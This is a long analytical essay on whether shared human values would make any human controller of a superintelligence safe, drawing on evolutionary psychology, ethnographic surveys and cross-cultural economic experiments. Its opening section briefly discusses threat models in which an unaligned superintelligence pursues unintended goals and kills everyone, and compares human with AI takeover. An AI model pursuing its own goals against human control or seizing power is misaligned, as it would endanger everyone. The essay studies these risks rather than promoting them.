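# Shared human values as a reason to trust any human controller of superintelligence

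## The argument from shared values and what it has to prove

Superintelligence usually means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work. People who take its arrival seriously debate whether anyone could control such a system and what would happen if someone did. One hopeful view is that all humans share a core of values, chiefly care for others, fairness and reciprocity (returning what one receives). On this view, a superintelligence that obeyed almost any human would leave the rest of humanity tolerably well off, while one with its own goals might kill everyone.

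The controller is the person whose wishes a superintelligence carries out. An AI has intent alignment when it does what its controller wants, so the same system would help one controller end malaria and another run a prison camp. An unaligned superintelligence pursues goals that nobody intended. In the standard example, it converts all the matter it can reach into paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, regard loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They expect the result to be that everyone dies, as the title of their book indicates.

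The argument also matters to people who would rather not build an autonomous superintelligence yet. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make humans smarter first. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, they write that aligning AI does not look unsolvable, but that humans are nowhere close to a solution and cannot reliably tell a real one from an imagined one. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, argues for relying on people because they come "pre-aligned", in that they share basic motivations and values and can usually follow one another's reasoning. Such plans can involve large enhancements. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on human intelligence amplification, describes the strong form as a gain of something like 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius.

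If the common core is weaker than the word "pre-aligned" implies, this plan yields very capable people with ordinary ambitions. The forum commenter jdp argues that nobody who fears machines smarter than people should be comfortable with humans of IQ 300 who keep "normal status drives". That seems fair up to a point, but an enhanced researcher would presumably still work among colleagues, rivals and courts, so trusting one would depend less on shared values than trusting a sole controller would.

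### Six premises

Defenders seldom write the argument out in full. It takes six premises.

1. Universality: every human society has the common core.
2. Possession: nearly every individual has it.
3. Scope: it covers everyone at the controller's mercy.
4. Priority: it outranks the controller's other values when they conflict.
5. Conduct: it governs what the controller does when nothing else restrains him.
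6. Extension: it still yields acceptable results when the controller acts on it with superintelligent means.

The argument from shared values concludes that no outcome under a human controller would fall below a certain floor. To favor a human controller over an unaligned superintelligence, it must show that this floor is better than what the superintelligence would do. If the superintelligence would kill everyone, the argument must at least rule out fates worse than extinction. A dreary tyranny would satisfy this, but the requirement is still demanding, because a controller with superintelligent means could inflict far more harm than any past tyrant.

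The presence of a value in every society does not show that every person holds it. A society can honour fairness in its proverbs and courts and still raise people who have no sense of it, and only one person has to end up in control. People who do hold the shared values may apply them only to some others, as when a general dotes on his children and starves a besieged city. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in the essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that a good deal of what humans want is selfish or partial: pleasure, status and flourishing for themselves, then for family and community. Two thorough egoists can have identical psychologies and still want incompatible things, since each wants the goods for himself. A person may also hold a shared value but rank it below others. An inquisitor may sincerely pity the heretic and burn him anyway, because something else matters more to him.

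Conduct is harder to judge from ordinary life, because law, reputation, retaliation and dependence on others all discourage people from behaving badly. Carlsmith remarks that people may or may not be happy with what their neighbours would do as superintelligent dictators, and that under present arrangements they largely don't have to find out. External constraints also shape what people say they value. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) cite the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of the practice. The example is somewhat encouraging, since a belief that began under pressure seems to have outlasted it. But it also suggests that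 some of the moral agreement now visible comes from pressures that a controller would no longer feel.

Extending familiar values is difficult because acting on them may lead to unfamiliar outcomes once the means are unlimited. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, partly because these serve almost any goal. Once technology has supplied plenty of them, people's goals can diverge. For example, a life optimized for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which someone who values satisfied preferences could regard as a loss. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking whether humanity will reach a nearly ideal future, and a floor, or minimum acceptable outcome, is much easier to reach. Disagreement about the best future doesn't threaten that floor. It would fail if a controller,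 out of real care, imposed on everyone a future that most of them would find horrifying.

### How strong a conclusion

People who accept some version of the argument draw three conclusions of different strengths from it, and do not always distinguish them. The strongest is that the outcome will stay above the limit whoever ends up in charge, which a single exception would refute. A weaker one is that a person who came to power in some realistic way would very likely stay above the limit. The weakest is only that human control is better on average than an unaligned superintelligence, with no floor on how bad the outcome could be.

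A high probability of a decent ruler does not guarantee a good average outcome, because the rare bad ruler may be bad enough to outweigh the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that extinction has a value of 0, that 95 controllers in 100 would bring about a future worth 1, and that the other five would bring about a future worth −10. The average is then 0.45, so human control beats extinction on average, even though five of the controllers would be worse than extinction. If the bad futures are worth −30 instead, the average drops to −0.55, although the same 95 people would still rule decently. Numbers like −30 are hard to dismiss because a bad ruler could cause astronomical suffering, meaning suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history.

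The claim that "any human controller" would be safe requires every controller to meet some minimum standard. The six premises do not establish this as they stand, because the possession premise contains the word "nearly". If 99 percent of eight billion people had the common core, 80 million would lack it. Dropping "nearly" would repair the logic, but very few people believe the resulting premise.

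The probabilistic version has a different difficulty, because it needs all of its premises to hold at once. Universality is a claim about societies, but the other five premises have to hold for the particular person in control. If each of those five had a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it did, the chance of all five holding would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. A controller for whom one of them failed might still rule well, out of vanity or indifference, but shared values would no longer be the reason to expect it. The probability also has to be estimated for the people who actually end up in control, and the struggle for power does not select them at random.

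### Who claims what

Hardly anyone explicitly claims that there is a floor on how badly any controller would rule. Some contributors to AI safety forums argue that a "minimally good" person would probably rule well. They reason that even the most powerful rulers of the past had to fear loss of power and death for themselves and their families. A controller with an intent-aligned superintelligence would have little to fear and could make everybody's life better simply by asking. Generosity would require almost no sacrifice, so anyone slightly more inclined to help than to harm would be good enough. The same people concede that sadists exist, that sociopaths seem overrepresented among the powerful, and that a sadist in permanent control could be worse than death. Their argument supports a floor with high probability, and it relies at least as much on abundance as on the common core of human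 values.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a bolder view, that under reasonably good conditions most people with power would come to understand what makes a future valuable and would want to bring it about. If so, even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. They don't believe this themselves, but they report that "a surprising number of readers" of their drafts did. The readers' view is again a claim about chances. It also depends on the dictator's values improving with reflection, whereas the argument from shared values is supposed to work with the values people already have.

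Carlsmith is sceptical but comes close to the probabilistic claim. He quotes Yudkowsky's view that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something with detailed inheritance from human morals. He points out that this makes human values necessary for a good future but does not show that they are sufficient, and he gives Stalin as an example of a human who might steer it badly. He still thinks many humans would do far better than paperclips. Even the comparison of averages is contested. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view that human takeover would be worse.

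In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that humans are not aligned with each other at any level of social organization above the individual, and that this makes it very hard to align an AI with "humans in general". His argument is an objection to treating human values as one coherent target. It is a weaker objection to the claim that humans share a minimum set of values, since people who disagree about abortion, taxes and God might all still refuse to torture strangers. Whether they would refuse is a factual question about each person, so Miller's question of "which humans?" still applies.

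### The argument from psychological unity

The best-known theoretical support for universality and possession comes from evolutionary biology. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from complex adaptations, the parts of an organism that need many genes working together. Suppose gene B is useful only alongside gene A. If a fraction p of the population carries A, and B confers an advantage s on those carriers, then B's average advantage is p × s, so selection favours B only weakly until A is common. In Yudkowsky's example, an adaptation needs six such genes, each independently at a frequency of one in ten. The chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and an individual who already has one of them still has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having the other five. The genes are therefore rarely useful and do not spread.

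Complex machinery must therefore accumulate piece by piece, with each gene becoming nearly universal before selection strongly favours the next. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so it would scramble any complex machinery that only some members of the species carried. Yudkowsky concludes that all humans have essentially the same complex adaptations, including those in the brain, apart from mutations that disable one. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He allows one exception, for differences between the sexes.

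Commenters under the essay thought this too strict. One pointed out that B can spread when only 20 percent of the population carries A, since selection at a fifth of its full strength may be enough. Another cited the giant cuttlefish, in which some males pass as females, as a case of two complex designs within one sex. These objections weaken the word "necessarily" more than the general claim, and it would still be surprising if large numbers of people lacked all the psychological mechanisms for caring about others.

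A commenter's remark about pity weakens the argument more. Even if everyone inherits the machinery for pity, the amount people feel ranges from a great deal to none, so knowing that the machinery is universal tells us very little about any particular person. The scholarly version of the argument allows for this variation. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) holds that genetic differences between people are generally limited to quantitative variation in the components of shared mechanisms. That variation is minor for the paper's purposes, but to someone at a controller's mercy, how much pity the controller feels could matter more than anything else about him. Another commenter, defending Yudkowsky, noted that as a man he carries the genes for building a uterus. He meant to show that bodies can vary even when genes are universal,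 but his example also shows that a person can carry the genes for a mechanism and never develop it.

The argument from biological unity also applies to harmful traits as much as to good ones. Yudkowsky cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes both keeping promises and sexual jealousy, and he counts anger and disgust among the emotions found in every known culture. Tooby and Cosmides stress that selection favours whatever helps an individual or its relatives reproduce, which is very different from favouring social harmony or welfare. So the argument offers some support for possession but none for priority, because if care is universal for these reasons, anger is too.

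Yudkowsky did not present the essay as a reason to trust rulers. When a reader guessed that it was preparing the ground for a more or less objective human morality, he replied that it was not. Later that summer, in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), he argued that two people who disagree about abortion can usually assume a common moral frame, and that one should reserve the thought "we are only different optimization processes" for paperclip maximizers. He wrote that even a psychopath shares the frame if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that cured him. But Yudkowsky allowed that some psychopaths might refuse, which is enough to put in doubt whether shared values guarantee a minimum standard for every controller. Those who would accept offer little more reassurance, because a psychopath who would choose the pill if fully informed still governs as a psychopath until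 he takes it.

Finally, people could share the same psychological machinery without sharing the same values. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish innate psychology, which they think is the same everywhere, from manifest psychology, the traits and behaviour it produces in particular circumstances. A female ant becomes a worker or a queen depending on her diet, with no difference in the genetic program. If human moral development responds to upbringing in a similar way, one human nature could produce societies with quite different rules about whom to help and whom to kill. We can't learn from genetics how much societies actually differ, so we have to compare them directly.

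## What the ethnographic record shows about shared moral rules

A value can be universal in three ways. Every society may have it, every society may rank it in the same place among its other values, or every society may apply it to the same cases and reach the same verdict. Evidence that every society has a value is much easier to find than evidence about ranking or application, and it doesn't show that societies rank or apply the value alike. Two societies may both value family and honest government but disagree about whether a judge should convict his brother. Two societies that both put fairness first may still apply it differently, with one giving everyone an equal share and the other paying people by how much they worked.

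The universality premise needs only presence in every society. Ranking and application bear on the premises of priority and scope.

For a long time, scholars could argue only from examples about whether any moral rules are present in every society. Donald Brown, the anthropologist whose list of universals Yudkowsky cited, claimed in *Human Universals* (1991) that every society has moral notions of reciprocity, generosity, empathy and property. The philosopher Jesse Prinz wrote in 2007 that nobody had yet identified a substantive universal moral rule. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) quote both men and attribute their disagreement to a lack of evidence. They note that Brown's book contains no data on the matter, so they treat its claims as hypotheses.

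### Seven rules in sixty societies

Their own theory, morality-as-cooperation, is that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, situations in which everyone involved can benefit. They take seven such problems from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, and match each with a kind of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They predict that people everywhere will regard all seven behaviours as morally good.

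To test this, they used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of thousands of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies). They studied a stratified random sample of 60 societies from six regions. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one professional ethnographer had stayed there for more than a year and knew the language. They collected the paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under "Ethics" or "Norms", added more through keyword searches and removed duplicates. That left 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources.

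Two authors each read all 3,460 paragraphs, compared notes and kept the 1,426 that seemed to bear on at least one of the seven behaviours. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded those paragraphs. The two sets of codes matched in 8,704 of 9,982 decisions, or 87 percent. That figure overstates the coders' reliability, because most paragraphs contain nothing about most of the behaviours and coders will often agree on "nothing here" by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.58 overall, which counts as moderate.

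For dividing disputed resources, kappa was only 0.14. The coders agreed on 1,241 of the 1,426 paragraphs (87 percent), but chance alone would have produced about 85 percent agreement. The third coder had counted sharing of any kind, while the authors wanted only cases in which a division settled or prevented a conflict. All three then resolved their discrepancies through discussion. They had disagreed only about whether a paragraph showed any approval or disapproval, never about which it showed, so the low kappa casts more doubt on how common fairness is than on whether people approve of it.

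In the end, 761 paragraphs yielded 962 observations of approval or disapproval, and 961 of them were approving.

| Behaviour | Societies with approval on record (of 60) | Approving paragraphs | Initial kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 | 0.75 |
| Helping kin | 47 | 214 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 | 0.47 |
| Reciprocating | 43 | 151 | 0.66 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 | 0.56 |
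| Being brave | 32 | 101 | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 | 0.14 |

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to their ethnographer, admire open theft because it shows dominance and a refusal to be intimidated. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approve of respect for property. Curry and colleagues suggest that respect for a show of strength had outweighed respect for property, which is plausible. But they also allow that people will condemn a cooperative act when it gets in the way of a larger one, and that could explain away almost any exception. The psychologist Paul Bloom wrote in one of four commentaries printed with the paper that he was uncertain what would falsify the theory.

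### What silence in the record can mean

The average society had 4.4 of the seven behaviours on record, and at least one society had only one. The others may have been present but unrecorded, since most of the ethnographers were not trying to catalogue morals. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43). They infer that thin coverage accounts for much of the variation and that their counts are probably too low. The inference is reasonable, though that correlation corresponds to only about 18 percent of the variance.

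Fairness is one of the three values in the common core, but it turned up in just nine societies, partly because of the narrow coding rule. Nine societies can't support a strong claim about all societies. If 28 percent of the world's societies condemned the peaceful division of disputed goods, nine picked at random would still all approve about 5 percent of the time, since 0.72⁹ is roughly 0.05. For property, which turned up in 54 societies, the same chance of unanimous approval corresponds to about 5 percent of societies disapproving, rather than 28 percent.

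A society might also not care about one of the seven, and a book about what people praise and condemn would show little sign of that. The researchers reply that they would have noticed any explicit statement of indifference and saw none, but this doesn't help much with indifference nobody thought to write down. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in supernatural punishment across 15 cultures, lists systematically missing data among the biases of databases coded from ethnographies.

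The search terms also made approval easier to find. In their supplement, Curry and colleagues list the words they searched for, including "loyalty", "hero", "coward" and "thief". They also told their coders to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. An ethnographer who writes "thief" has usually already recorded disapproval, since taking things in a way that nobody minds is called something else. The result of 961 out of 962 therefore makes the test seem harder than it was. However, the searches also included "nepotism" and "revenge", which might well have turned up disapproval, and a society that despised people for helping their relatives would have been hard to miss.

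Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to the whole archive in *Moral universals*, using a computer to count words in ethnographic accounts of morality from 256 societies, the original 60 and 196 new ones. They and five colleagues first listed words for acting on each of the seven values and for violating it, 519 entries in all. They then expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words, and removed synonyms for unrelated senses of the words. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor variations by region and by how people got their food. The computer's results were consistent with the earlier hand-coding.

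This makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unrepresentative by chance. But the new societies come from the same archive, so if the ethnographers tended to record some morals and ignore others, that bias affects both samples. Counting words is also cruder than having a person read the texts, because it measures the ethnographer's vocabulary and is a poor guide to how the people described would judge a particular act.

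### What the shared rules permit

Even if all seven rules are present everywhere, they do not closely match the common core of care, fairness and reciprocity. The table has no row for care because Curry and colleagues consider the term too generic. The ethnographies they studied contained ample praise for sharing and generosity, but the researchers often could not tell whether people shared with kin, group members, friends or people in general. That difference is crucial for anyone who is not among the controller's kin, group or friends.

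Many of the examples in the codebook that the coders worked from would not reassure the controller's subjects. Reciprocity includes taking revenge for an injury as well as returning favours and paying debts. Helping kin includes avenging a relative's death. Helping one's group includes taking its side in a dispute, giving its members preferential treatment and going to war to defend it. Respect means deference and obedience to those higher up. Respect for property means not stealing, "from your group at least". A ruler who rewarded his followers, crushed his enemies and demanded obedience could be acting on several of the seven rules at once.

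Broad categories also hide disagreement. The reciprocity examples include both taking revenge and forgiving people who apologize, so a society that favors revenge and one that favors forgiveness would both count as valuing reciprocity. Older comparative studies cited in the paper show how much societies differ over revenge. In one, vengeance by kin groups was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral imperative in 38 of them. In another, the prevailing norms prescribed revenge in 48 of 80. In the same body of work, loyalty to the local community was moderate or higher in 77 of 83 societies, and loyalty to the wider society was moderate or higher in 60 of 84. People in most places seem to value loyalty but extend it less readily to larger groups.

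Bloom proposed a better candidate for a universal moral rule that protects people, a ban on unprovoked harm. He wrote that if you walk up to someone anywhere in the world and punch them in the face, you will have a lot to answer for. He thinks such harm may be at the core of morality, and even the youngest babies that psychologists can test seem to disapprove of it. The authors disagree. In their reply, they predict that people will condemn harm that undermines cooperation, approve of harm that supports it, such as punishment and self-defence, and see harm as morally neutral in some zero-sum contests, including some aspects of conflict between groups. If they are right, the controller can't have inherited a general rule against hurting people, because there isn't one. If Bloom is right, there may be one, but the seven categories can't confirm it because they don't include harm.

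The account of fairness is worse for people without power. In the bargaining models that Curry and colleagues draw on, the parties divide a resource in proportion to their bargaining power, so they get equal shares only if they are equally powerful. A controller with a superintelligence would need very little from anyone, so on these models everyone else would get very little. The economist Herbert Gintis, in a commentary that mostly praises the paper, traces human morality partly to the invention of lethal weapons. He argues that once any man could kill any other in his sleep, strength alone could no longer keep a leader in power, and leaders had to persuade. A superintelligence could protect its controller from such attacks, so the controller would have less need to persuade anyone.

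The theory leaves some room for hope. According to the theory, humans mostly follow inherited rules without working out each time what would benefit them, and they may keep their moral sentiments even when those sentiments no longer benefit them. A controller might therefore stay fair out of something like habit. But a catalogue of moral codes can't show how long that habit would last, which depends on how durable the sentiments are.

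### Ranking and application

Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their sources let them record only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it or how they resolved conflicts between values. Their impression was that societies ranked the seven values differently: some put family before the group and others did the reverse, and one treated revenge as an overwhelming duty while another put group solidarity ahead of it. They also found 18 passages that described two of the values in conflict, half of them between helping family and helping the group.

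Such conflicts can divide even a single tradition. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, recalls that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow righteousness over his father when the two conflict. Wong doubts that any framework would justify one correct answer to every serious conflict of this kind.

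Folklore also suggests that societies differ in which values they emphasise. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke analysed the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that universalist moral values were more prominent in groups with more exposure to markets, as indicated by money and trade between communities. Markets may have caused part of this difference, though Enke calls the evidence for that tentative. Prominence in folklore isn't quite the same as priority in a hard choice, but the variation is still a reason to doubt that all societies rank values the same way.

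Agreement weakens further once people apply a rule to cases. Respect for property was the most widespread of the seven, yet Curry and colleagues noticed considerable variation in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A slaveholder and an abolitionist could both follow a rule against stealing while disagreeing about whether a person can be property. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* reports that the relative weight of intentions and outcomes also appears to vary across people and contexts, and that some scholars see it as a major difference between cultures. Where outcomes weigh more, a person who causes harm by accident may face blame that another society would reserve for deliberate harm.

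The findings are therefore compatible with a good part of the relativist position. The executive board of the American Anthropological Association wrote in 1947 that all societies have ideas of right and wrong, but that one people may see as antisocial what another holds to be a human right. Curry and colleagues cite the statement as an example of the view that morality varies dramatically, but their data don't contradict it, since two peoples can share all seven rules and still disagree about rights. Prinz doubted that any moral rules or domains were universal, but the 60 societies are decent evidence that some domains are. His remark that the rules people live by vary across cultures still holds, because "respect property" gives no guidance until people have settled who owns what.

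Other critics object that much of morality has nothing to do with cooperation. Bloom mentions the treatment of corpses and the condemnation of masturbation and homosexuality. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mention the Indian norm against killing cows, which they blame for overgrazing and starvation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review of the field, adds that the theory neglects disgust. Curry and colleagues answer that many of these norms may be cooperative. Cows may be family or symbols of the group, and sexual morals may solve problems of cooperation over sex. Where parents arrange marriages, for example, eloping defies one's elders, which they think could explain why some people consider it honourable to punish the couple. If they are right, cooperative morality can include honour killings, which makes its universality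 much less comforting.

The 2019 paper calls the seven rules "plausible candidates" for universals. Curry went further in Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, saying that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". Bloom points to utilitarian friends who deny that kinship has any special moral weight, and to anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues reply that such people are outliers. This reply is a fair defence of the universality premise, but it doesn't support the possession premise.

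People who share a rule also tend to prefer the version that suits them. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which two players earned a sum of money together, with one doing three times as much work as the other. The player who worked more thought it fairer to split the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Curry and colleagues accept the point and say their theory predicts it, since people offered several ways to cooperate will favour the one that benefits them most. A controller could therefore divide the world's wealth by contribution, count his superintelligence's work as his own, and sincerely believe the result is fair.

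## Care, fairness and reciprocity in experiments across societies

Ethnographies mostly record what people praise and condemn. Experiments can show what people do when a choice costs them money. They can also separate the three values in the common core, which people tend to mention together.

Care means helping people because they are in need, such as when they are hungry, hurt or frightened. Fairness means dividing things by a standard, such as equal shares or pay in proportion to work. Reciprocity means treating others according to what they have done or could do, so it covers returning a favour, taking revenge, and helping someone who may be useful later. A farmer with a spare sack of grain would give it to the neighbour whose children are starving if he acted out of care. If he acted out of fairness, he might divide it among the labourers who brought in the harvest. If he acted out of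 reciprocity, he would give it to the man who lent him a plough last spring, or to one whose plough he hopes to borrow next spring.

In ordinary life, the same neighbour may be hungry, hard-working and able to lend a plough, so an observer can learn little about why someone gives him grain. The motive matters a lot when the giver holds all the power. A controller who only reciprocates has no reason to help a starving neighbour with nothing to offer, while one who cares about him still does.

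### Babies and helpers

If people have some moral sense before they can talk, it would be hard to explain by upbringing alone, and the possession premise would look stronger. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) became famous for this reason. The experimenters showed babies of 6 and 10 months a puppet show in which a Climber tried and failed to get up a steep hill. In some scenes a Helper bumped the Climber up, and in others a Hinderer bumped it down. After many viewings, the babies were allowed to reach for one of the two characters, and both age groups favoured the Helper.

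Other laboratories had trouble getting the same result. Critics argued in 2012 that the babies were responding to superficial features of the show, not to helping. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports a version of the study run with detailed advice from Hamlin, using animated videos and somewhat older infants. Sixteen of the 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

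The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant study in many laboratories. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 of them in the analysis. Of the infants who saw the original story, 49.34 percent chose the Helper. The others saw the characters push an inanimate object up or down the hill, so that nobody was being helped, and 55.85 percent of them chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. If about half of the 567 saw the original story, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points, so a true preference much above 55 percent is unlikely for this show and these ages.

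This doesn't prove that babies are indifferent to helping. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), including Hamlin, look back on the project in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. They say it is difficult to tell whether the failure reflects the babies, the method that all 37 laboratories used, or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. A later experiment, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, did find the preference, using a scene with a ball and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, but it is harder to interpret, since a baby may look longer at something because they like it or because it is surprising or confusing.

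Bloom's suggestion that even very young babies disapprove of unprovoked harm therefore has weaker support than it seemed to have when he made it in 2019. Even a successful replication would give only limited support to the argument from shared values, because a baby who reaches for the Helper is choosing company and has not helped anyone, and tyrants also like helpful people. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom say such judgments are useful for telling friend from foe and finding suitable partners, which has more to do with reciprocity than with care.

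### Dividing a sum of money

Fairness is easier to study, because adults can divide real money. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum to share with a second player, the responder. Suppose the proposer offers 20 coins out of 100. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the other 80. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. They play once and never learn each other's identity. A responder who wanted only money would accept a single coin, so a proposer who expected this would offer only one.

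University students behave quite differently. They most often offer half, offer between 40 and 45 percent on average, and refuse an offer of 20 percent about half the time. The refusals are better evidence that students are not purely selfish, because refusing costs the responder money, while a generous offer may only be prudent. If responders refuse 20 coins half the time, offering 20 earns the proposer 0.5 × 80 = 40 coins on average, whereas an even split that responders always accept earns 50. A perfectly selfish student who knew this would offer half, and students do offer less when the recipient cannot refuse.

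Students are also a narrow sample of humanity. In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders, slash-and-burn gardeners and small farmers in 12 countries. Players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided a sum worth at least a day's local wages. The researchers also ranked the societies by how much people gained from cooperating in everyday life. The table shows nine of the 15 societies, and a higher rank means larger gains.

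| Society | Gains from cooperation (rank) | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 7 | 57% | 4 of 20* |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 6 | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 2 | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 3 | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 3 | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 1 | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 4 | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 1 | 26% | 1 of 21 |
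| Quichua (Ecuador) | 1 | 25% | 0 of 14 |

*In Lamalera the experimenter showed responders invented offers, averaging 30 percent, in place of the real ones.

In no society did people play as the selfish model predicts. This is good evidence for a weak form of universality, in which something besides their own takings affects how people divide money in every society studied. This seems to be true at high stakes too. In other experiments that Henrich and colleagues review, the basic pattern held with sums worth up to three months' income.

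Societies differ widely in what share they consider acceptable. The most common offer ranged from 15 percent to 50 percent, depending on the society. More than three quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30 percent, and responders turned down only one. The Hadza refused nine of the 21 offers that gave them 20 percent or less. The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as readily as offers below it. In those societies, accepting a large unrequested gift can put the receiver in the giver's debt, which helps explain why they refused high offers.

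Fear of refusal doesn't fully explain the generous offers. For every group with at least one refusal, Henrich and colleagues used the responders' behavior to estimate the offer that would have earned a proposer the most. The average offer was always higher. Some of the excess could be caution, since proposers didn't know the refusal rates and those who disliked risk might have offered extra. But the Aché offered nearly half even though their responders refused nothing, and it is hard to believe that they did so only out of caution.

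The responders' behaviour is less encouraging than the proposers' for someone living under a controller. In about half of the societies, responders acted much as the selfish model predicts and accepted what they were offered, although in a few of these nobody had made a low offer. Refusal works in the experiments because the proposer loses their share, but a controller would lose nothing if his subjects refused his offer.

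### Which division counts as fair

People can agree that divisions should be fair and still disagree about what a fair division is. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this question, reports an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Participants decided on bonuses for real workers on an online labour platform, where either performance or a lottery could determine who was better off (AlphaGalileo press release, *Luck or merit?*). The participants had no money of their own at stake. They acted as third parties whose choices had real consequences for the workers (Science Norway, *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*).

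The economists sort people's choices into three views of fairness. Suppose one worker has a bonus and another has none. An egalitarian evens out the difference whatever caused it. A meritocrat leaves it alone if the first worker performed better, but evens it out if the first worker won a draw. A libertarian leaves it alone in both cases. Across the world, the source of the inequality affected people's decisions much more than the cost of redistributing did, so the distinction between luck and performance has wide appeal.

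Beyond that, countries disagree, mainly about how to treat gains from luck. Almås and colleagues found that the meritocratic view was most common in the West, with substantial support for the other two views in many countries. In China and India, according to AlphaGalileo, most people opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. People within a country also differ. In an earlier review, *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) report that richer people are more meritocratic than their poorer compatriots, so we could not tell which standard a controller holds from his nationality alone.

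Under an ordinary government, these disputes are about tax rates, but under a controller of superintelligence they could decide whether most people own anything. Whoever ends up in that position will probably owe it partly to luck, such as being born in the right decade or joining the right company. An egalitarian or a meritocrat would therefore see a case for sharing the resulting wealth. A libertarian in the sense used here could keep all of it and consider himself perfectly fair, and many people in the world's two most populous countries would find that reasonable.

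Need plays no part in any of the three views. An egalitarian who divides medicine equally between a sick person and a healthy one has followed his standard, and so has a meritocrat who pays a disabled worker nothing for producing nothing. Most people temper their standard with some compassion, but that compassion is a form of care, not part of the standard. So the experiment gives good evidence that people everywhere have views about fairness, but hardly any about whether they would look after those who cannot earn, win or bargain for a share.

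### Cooperation and punishment

Public-goods games test reciprocity in groups. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and can put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. A player who puts in 10 coins gets 5 back and so loses 5, while the other three gain 5 each. Each player therefore earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, but all four end up with 20 coins if everyone contributes everything and only 10 if nobody contributes.

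When students play this game once, they contribute between 40 and 60 percent on average, and most give either everything or nothing. Henrich and colleagues ran versions of the game in several of their societies. Machiguenga players contributed 22 percent on average and none gave everything, while students at the University of Michigan contributed 43 percent under the same rules. Orma players averaged 58 percent, and everyone gave something. But when students play repeatedly with the same partners, contributions decline towards zero, probably because people stop giving when they see others holding back.

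Letting players punish each other can stop the decline, at least in some places. In *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), students in 16 cities played a repeated public-goods game in which they could pay to reduce another player's earnings. Players in every city punished free riders, who take from the common pot without contributing. But in some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. It was rare in places such as Boston and Nottingham. In some other cities players punished generous contributors as heavily as free riders, and in several, antisocial punishment was strong enough to cancel the benefit that punishment otherwise brings to cooperation.

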